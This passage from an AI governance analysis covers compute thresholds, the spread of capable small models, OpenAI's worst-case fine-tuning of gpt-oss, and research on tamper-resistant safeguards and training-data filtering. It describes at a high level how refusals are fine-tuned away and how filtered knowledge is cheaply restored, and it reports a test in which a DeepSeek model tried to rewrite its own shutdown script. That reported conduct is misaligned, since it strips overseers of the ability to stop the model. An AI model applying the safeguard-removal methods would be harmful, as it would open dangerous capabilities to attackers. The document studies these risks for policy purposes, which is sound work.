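Inference compute is the least visible of these mechanisms to a threshold. DeepSeek had its models answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, higher than R1's score for single answers, with no change to its weights. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens, so the most computation this could take per question is

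64 × 32,768 × 2 × (7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP

which is a tiny fraction of any training run. But GPT-4o, which rarely found the right answer, gained only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting helps a model that is often right, and it needs answers that a computer can compare, such as numbers. It would do much less for an essay or a plan.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European threshold, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them covers inference. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model answering in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, though DeepSeek's voting results point the same way. Hardware also limits heavy inference. Someone with one gaming card can wait an hour for a single answer, but cannot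 run thousands of such jobs at once without renting hardware, and a cloud company can see who rents it.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Ho and colleagues, whose sixfold yearly estimate the previous section used, began by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained the different sizes in each family with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability:

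e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k. The first Llama family alone gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and with statistical error the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9. They also left out distilled models, because the compute used in such a model's final training run does not explain its ability. Their figure therefore measures how fast the compute needed for training falls for developers who have no stronger model to copy. DeepSeek found that training with a stronger model to copy can take far less compute.

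Other estimates vary as widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of 3, taken from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure and threefold a cautious one, but both are rough.

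A separate line of research measures ability per parameter, which matters more for what fits on a private machine. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has

A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To build the reference curve, the researchers trained small models of up to 0.8 billion parameters, worked out how their errors fell as model size and training text increased, and used larger open models to convert errors into benchmark scores. They applied the curve to 29 open models that had only been pre-trained, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from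 Tsinghua University, gives an updated doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall about elevenfold in a year.

The elevenfold and sixfold figures are consistent because density rises when a developer trains a small model on more text. The reference curve assumes training on a trillion tokens, while Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion. Part of the gain in density therefore comes from extra training compute, which counts toward a compute threshold, although Qwen3-8B is still far below 10^25 FLOP.

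It is also not safe to project the doubling far ahead. Over three years, it would shrink a model more than a thousandfold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example of only a tenfold reduction, from a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 to a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 that matches it on general tests.

Xiao and colleagues also found that pruned and distilled models usually have a lower density than the larger models they came from. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's results, because DeepSeek added reasoning to small models that were already well trained instead of compressing a larger model.

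### What runs on a gaming card

Epoch AI measures the spread of ability more directly, by estimating how long it takes a model that fits on one top gaming card to match the best model in the world. Its estimate is 6 to 12 months. Its example card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, costs under $2,500. Epoch AI says the estimate is based on several measures, including GPQA, the broad knowledge test MMLU, a combined index and LMArena, where people compare two models' answers.

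| Small open model | Released | Score | Earlier leading model at that level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | April 2024 | 33% | Claude 2, July 2023 | 9 months |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 47% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 7 months |
| R1 distilled 32B | January 2025 | 62% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74% | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |

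Smaller models improved just as quickly. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into Qwen3-8B, which then scored 61% on GPQA, up from 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model from January. The newer model takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and its score roughly matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from October 2024.

Epoch AI's scores end in August 2025. If the gap has stayed the same, a gaming card in December 2026 can run models that match, on these tests, the best models from some time between December 2025 and June 2026. The cautious end of that range corresponds to the generation of GPT-5.1, which Ho and colleagues counted among the most capable models in late 2025. A regulator who finds a dangerous ability in a new frontier model should therefore plan on a year or less before a model with similar scores runs on private machines. The estimate also depends on quantization, and a compressed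 copy may score slightly lower than the published result.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^25 in about 1.3 years, the figure used earlier in the case for a lower American threshold. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop takes log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years. The table extends this calculation to other published rates and to 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter model.

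| Yearly fall in compute | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At Clark's price of $104 million for 10^26 operations, matching such a model two years later would cost about $1.7 million at the sixfold rate and $6.8 million at the threefold rate. Barnett points out that a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that compute-based control would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. An A100 running for a year at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^21 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold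 a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would be within reach of that chip in just under six years, or in about nine years if it falls threefold. Nobody can be confident that either rate will last that long.

Falling training costs help leading developers as well as those behind them. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes two effects. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and a developer with an unchanged budget gets a better model (the performance effect). Companies with the most compute gain from the performance effect and so tend to reach new abilities first, and the access effect later brings those abilities to everyone else. Ho and colleagues' figures show how strong the performance effect is. On their scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better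 methods alone would have delivered about 0.3 of that with no increase in training compute.

A fixed threshold can therefore cover the most capable new models but miss models that match them two years later. Suppose a company trains the most capable model of its year with 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts it under the American laws. Two years later, at the sixfold rate, another developer can match it with about 5.6 × 10^24, below both the American and the European thresholds. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the first company may by then have moved on to a run 16 times larger, which the laws also cover.

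Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore recommend that the largest developers test for dangerous abilities and share what they find, because those developers will usually see the abilities first. They also recommend that governments use the time before the abilities spread to prepare defences. This is a good argument for a threshold at the frontier, but it doesn't help regulate the models that come later. It also assumes that leading developers keep using their savings for bigger runs, which Anthropic mostly did not do in 2026.

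Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. That would keep the threshold close to the compute used to train the leading models, but a regulator tracking one dangerous ability would have to lower the threshold every year.

### What small models still lack

These rates come from benchmarks, which tend to overstate small models' abilities. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests, so the real gap may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from August 2025, has not overtaken GPT-4o in general, though it scored 61% on GPQA, well above GPT-4o's 49%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scored 52% and GPT-4o scored 74%.

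Factual knowledge is the clearest weakness of small models, and better training does not seem to fix it. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't work out the year a minor museum opened unless it has stored that fact. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that the share a model answers correctly rises steadily with its number of parameters. Across 100 open models, newer ones showed no measurable gain in factual knowledge over older ones of the same size, although the densing law would have predicted a clear improvement. Parameter count is therefore a fairly good guide to a model's factual knowledge, even though it is a poor basis for a threshold. Earlier research that Li cites estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model can hold at most 2 to 4 GB of facts, while DeepSeek-V3 can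 hold about 84 times as much.

The gap between small and leading models depends on how much a test relies on knowledge. In DeepSeek's results, o1-mini scored far higher than GPT-4o on AIME (63.6% to 9.3%) but far lower on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (7.0% to 38.2%). By Epoch AI's figures, gpt-oss-20b was 8 months behind leading models on the combined index and 11 months behind on GPQA, but 15 months behind on MMLU-Pro.

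This may not give much protection. A user can give a small model the documents it needs or connect it to a search engine, and these models reason well over supplied text. Li's questions are also about obscure facts, whereas much dangerous knowledge is in textbooks that a small model may well have learned. The limit should matter most for knowledge that is rare and hard to look up, such as the practical tricks of a laboratory method.

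The distilled models' ability at long tasks is harder to judge, because DeepSeek tested them only on self-contained problems with answers that a computer can check. R1's own results give some reason for caution. R1 scored five times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME, but slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified (49.2% against 50.8%), which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. DeepSeek also reported that R1 was worse than V3 at calling outside tools and at multi-turn conversations, both of which an AI agent needs.

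Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in about 90% of attempts, compared with 37% for a model at 99%. Two models with nearly the same score on single questions can therefore differ widely in how often they finish long tasks. But DeepSeek attributed R1's weak results in software engineering to how little reinforcement learning it had done there, because the tests take so long to run, and it planned to do more. A shortage of training is much easier to fix than a shortage of parameters, so regulators have less reason to expect small models to stay weak at long tasks than to expect them to keep knowing fewer facts.

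## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the assumption that guardrails will be removed

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the guardrails, so before the release it retrained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as the company could make it. It published the weights only after concluding that even this version fell short of its internal danger threshold.

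### Two capable models below both thresholds

The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and fits on one 80 GB data-centre chip. The smaller one has about 21 billion and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, OpenAI measured 80.1% for the larger model and 71.5% for the smaller one. Seven months earlier, DeepSeek had reported the same 71.5% for R1, which needs a server. The smaller model also scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, compared with 49.2% for R1. A model small enough for a laptop could therefore already do some of the work of an agent.

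OpenAI gave no figure for training compute, but its model card puts the larger model's training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At full 16-bit speed, that would be

(2.1 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.9 × 10^14 operations per second) ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total is about 3 × 10^24 operations. Even this may be too high, because by the 6 × N × D formula it implies nearly 100 trillion training tokens, and OpenAI mentions only "trillions" of tokens. The smaller model took almost ten times fewer chip-hours, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

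Training the larger model therefore took about a third of the compute set by the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and 3% of that set by the American threshold of 10^26. Both models are above 10^23, so they count as general-purpose models in the EU. The rules for that tier do not require safety testing, so OpenAI's test was voluntary.

### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. The company could still sell that product because it controlled the guardrails. It would not control the guardrails on a downloaded model, so it asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach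 High.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a version that someone has retrained. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could spend about as much on modifying gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI spent on chips for its training run, which comes to about $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

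OpenAI first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using relevant problems and web browsing, and another in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles. It kept the weights of both versions private.

The biology version did well on written knowledge and less well on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI compared its scores with those of PhD scientists.

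| Biology test | Expert baseline | Worst-case gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answer) | Below |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below |

On the long written questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. Removing the refusals and adding the extra training raised its score above the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to removing refusals and letting it use a browser, so an attacker with much less money could probably achieve much of the same improvement.

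Extra training in cybersecurity made little difference. The original model never refused these tasks, so there was no guardrail to remove. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the retrained version scored three percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. Neither model completed without help any of five simulated attacks on a network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which narrow training in hacking would not fix.

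The team also compared the models with others already available. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests and trailed it on the others. It was generally more capable than three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), though on most tests at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field.

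METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published what a model must score to count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them.

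The margin below the High threshold may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold and notes that it had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests in an earlier assessment. Scoring slightly below o3 is therefore weak evidence of safety, and outsiders could not check how large the margin was.

### Absolute risk and marginal risk

The argument for such a test is that a company can delay publishing a model's weights but cannot take them back afterward. Once the weights are public, neither service filters nor trained refusals can be relied on, so the developer has to judge the model by what it can do without them.

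That judgement can be based on absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the unguarded model. Marginal risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, is how much the release adds to the risk society already faces from existing models and other technologies. A model that matches dangerous models already on the internet has high absolute risk but low marginal risk.

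OpenAI asked about marginal risk after it had concluded that gpt-oss was below High. When comparing a model with those already public is a second condition like this, it can only make a release rule stricter. But a developer can also use the comparison to excuse releasing a dangerous model, by arguing that others like it are already public.

The excuse has some merit, because if an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists many such benefits, including independent safety research and defenders' ability to run models on their own systems.

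### How small steps add up

The weakness of the marginal argument is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose experts score 60 on a test of some dangerous skill, the best public model scores 40, and developers release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best public one. After seven releases, the best public model could score 61, slightly above the experts, even though every developer followed the rule.

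The apparent marginal risk of gpt-oss shrank while OpenAI was testing it, because other developers released competing open models. At first the main open comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and the outside evaluator SecureBio found that the worst-case version of gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with it. Once OpenAI published the weights, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for judging the marginal risk of the next developer's model.

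The least cautious developer can therefore set the standard for all the others. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. So the developers of the models that made gpt-oss look unremarkable by comparison had apparently published no such tests.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to the Chinese models in its comparison, so those models must be capable of more harm than their scores suggest. This difference probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

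The comparison with o3 tends to understate the risk of an open release. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get by tricking the hosted model or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. But OpenAI can detect that kind of misuse on its own service and close the account. It can't do so when someone runs an open model on a private machine, so an open model can add to the danger even if it scores no higher than a closed one.

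Closed models are also a poor fixed reference because they keep improving. In September 2026, thirteen months after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open model far weaker than Astra could still be dangerous.

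Supporters of marginal analysis can answer that nobody has to use it alone. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High or Critical levels without any clear jump, and they ask developers to consider absolute risk too. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. Both recommendations depend on an absolute limit that does not rise whenever someone else publishes a model. But once another company has crossed that limit, a developer that respects it gives up business without removing the danger.

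### What a developer's test can miss

A developer's best effort gives a lower bound on what others can achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that other methods might have drawn more capability from it. METR adds that OpenAI's definition of an attacker left out better-resourced actors. For example, a biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then adapt for harm.

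The result of such a test therefore depends on the attacker the developer assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify this attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time before testing. This would make tests comparable and make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results, but it would not show that the list of attackers was complete.

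OpenAI replies that few attackers could match its effort. It used the training methods behind its best reasoning models and a generous budget, then tried several ways to get better results from the trained model. Letting the model answer the biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not help. Other methods added at most four percentage points in cybersecurity. Repeated attempts did help with the hacking puzzles, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

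These replies are good evidence about August 2025 but much weaker evidence about later years, because users can later connect the same weights to better search tools, combine them with other models or train them further on data that did not exist at the time of the test. Casper and colleagues point out that even a model without knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a textbook or a scientific paper. They also cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's abilities well above those advertised.

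By the time such tools exist, most old open models will probably matter little, because attackers will prefer newer and stronger ones. But that depends on others having released something more dangerous in the meantime, which is the same gradual rise that makes marginal comparisons unreliable. A developer can allow for future tools by keeping its open models well below the danger level. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework recommends lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, but for other reasons: more people can modify an open model, and they can use it in settings that the developer does not control. OpenAI did not say how much margin it had left.

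OpenAI ran the worst-case test only on the more capable of the two models, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the upper limit. The framework also cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. Removing safeguards from a smaller model therefore adds less danger, but only compared with larger models of the same period. As training methods improve, small models gain the abilities, and presumably the gap, of older large ones. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and that safe releases will then need new methods. OpenAI had already tried reducing the biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but the model's biology scores were about what one would expect without the reduction.

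### How developers handled the question in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines adopted OpenAI's approach for its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* does not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard. The company fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. It also had four outside organizations test Inkling, and it considered whether features such as image and audio input could make a harmful ability easier to use, which a comparison of test scores would miss.

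However, its release decisions rested mainly on marginal risk. The company argued that models at least as strong were already downloadable and that defenders already had to contend with them. It acknowledged that this reasoning would have to change as its models approached the frontier. For stronger models, it proposes widening access in stages, from vetted users to monitored public use to published weights, and stopping at any stage if the evidence does not support going further. One stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain a model that stays on the company's machines. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the safety argument for keeping access revocable is sound.

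Concordia AI and Z.AI go further in their framework, calling worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They would allow full release only if the remaining risk is also acceptable for modified versions, including uncensored ones. Models with tolerable risks would get a restricted or staged release, and those that cross a red line would not be released. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3, starting with vetted security partners and publishing the weights last.

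DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report in the Beijing News, the company will test any model it plans to publish a second time with the service's protections switched off. It will rank each model separately in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the three levels:

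| Level in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety tests |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Extra analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above the closed frontier | Evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

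The upper two levels combine relative and absolute tests. The lowest relies more on relative tests, and its limit rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model. Switching off the service's filters is also a milder test than OpenAI's, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Neither report mentions fine-tuning the model for harm. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, and brings in outside experts when necessary.

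ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI's framework, published the same month, leaves out loss of control because Concordia AI saw no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. The shutdown result is some evidence that open release could make it worse, because anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the guardrails out.

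### Whether any law requires the test

No American or European law described so far explicitly requires a developer to fine-tune its model for harm before publishing the weights. California's SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. The vetoed SB 1047 would have come closer by requiring developers to test for the risks of later modification. European law requires adversarial testing only for the upper tier, models with systemic risk, and an open-weight provider could hardly do that testing without considering modified versions.

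Zhang similarly concludes that, for weapons and hacking risks, governments have mostly required transparency from companies rather than particular technical measures. In July 2026, however, the Trump administration reviewed GPT-5.6 before OpenAI made it public, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. That was a closed model, so OpenAI could still have changed or withdrawn it after release.

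The strictest rules would not apply to a model like gpt-oss-120b, because its training compute is below both thresholds. If OpenAI had skipped the worst-case test and relied on the model's refusals when it published the weights, neither law would have required it to do more.

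## Experiments on guardrails meant to survive fine-tuning

OpenAI had good reason to assume that someone would remove the guardrails from gpt-oss, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo ordinary refusal training. Researchers have been trying to build guardrails that cost more to undo. Some train a finished model to resist tampering, and others filter dangerous material out of the training text. Filtering has worked better, but on the research models tested so far, an attacker with the right data could restore the missing knowledge for less than $100 of computing.

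### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later fine-tuning fail. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model towards a harmful ability, then adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning adds as little of that ability as possible. Another part of the training preserves the model's ordinary abilities. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, applied it to weapons knowledge and to refusals, and reported that it was the first to withstand rigorous attacks.

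*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later studies by outside researchers found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers attack it, even the best defences last only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text.

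One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow class of simulated attacks, but a real attacker can use a different kind. Small changes to an attack's settings can also determine whether it works. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, because studies differ in their attacks, assumptions about attackers and metrics. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, some with added defences.

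### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, worked on the training text instead. They built a two-stage filter for text about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The first stage searched each document for terms from a list that a language model drew up from about 24,000 papers on the subject. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples judged the rest. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

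The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the European Union's lower threshold, and the models were weaker than commercial ones of the same size. The strictest version dropped every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a final training stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and dropped 5% of the documents there.

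The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of four-option biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. The team saw no loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, though they caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

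Next they fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training.

The main limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, prevented this and worked well in combination with filtering. But no defence held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

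O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need help choosing among papers and understanding them. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of how much worse a large model with a search tool does at such work when it lacks the knowledge itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and models that have the knowledge may also search better than models that lack it.

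### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

One experiment shows the difference between missing and suppressed knowledge. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. The unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their weapons-related knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. The Wikipedia articles are very unlikely to have taught the unfiltered models so much specialised biology that quickly, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights, and circuit breaking had only blocked access to it.

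A model trained on filtered data has no hidden knowledge of the filtered subject to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it that subject, which takes suitable text as well as computation. A business that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to weaken the guardrail by accident.

The computation is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs would cost about $50. Such a run uses about 1/1,800 of the computation that trained the model, and they treat it as enough to restore what the filter removed.

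Suitable text may be harder to get. The biology papers and questions the team used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But this difficulty protects a model only until somebody shares such a collection or a model already trained on it.

In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is fair for the attempts the team made but too strong as a general claim. The paper says that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount.

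### Which harms filtering can reduce

Filtering works best on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biology is of this kind, because it depends on specific protocols, conditions and reagents that a model learns from particular papers and could not easily work out. The company treats this as a hypothesis, because a model that reasons well enough might work out some of what the filter removed.

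Filtering training data is much less effective at changing a model's attitudes and manners. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which other researchers removed toxic or other harmful text from the training data, then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, so removing examples does little to prevent either behaviour and may make the model worse at recognising what it should refuse.

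Hacking is harder to filter out of training text, because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers use much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, mainly general weaknesses limited the model's hacking. If that is typical, a model that gets better at long programming tasks will also get better at hacking, whatever its developer left out of the training text.

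In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and directed what it learned from text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp into a separate module for each. Deleting a module removed most of what the model had learned from that text, about as well as filtering out the text would have, and did little damage elsewhere. They measured how well the model predicted research papers and Lisp code, but did not test whether it could break into a computer. The result suggests that a developer can remove a niche subject or a rare programming language, but it doesn't show that a developer can remove hacking ability from a model that programs well.

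The details of filtering also matter, but developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how, so Casper and colleagues could not explain why OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss did worse than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What the 2026 experiments added

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, asked whether filtering training data still works as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. One filter dropped whole documents, and another removed only the medical words and phrases within a document, which catches stray medical passages without discarding the rest of the document.

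Filtering had more effect on larger models. The largest model trained with the document filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With the word-level filter, the fraction was one seven-thousandth. The word-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. It was also easier than the unfiltered model to train to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must know a dangerous subject to recognise it.

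In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. They measured how many tokens of medical papers the model had to train on to match an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, filtering alone required 0.10 million tokens and the combination required 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the combination required only three times as many tokens as filtering alone. Combining the defences damaged the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

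Twenty times a small number is still small. By the formula used throughout, the fine-tuning takes

6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP

which an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in under two minutes.

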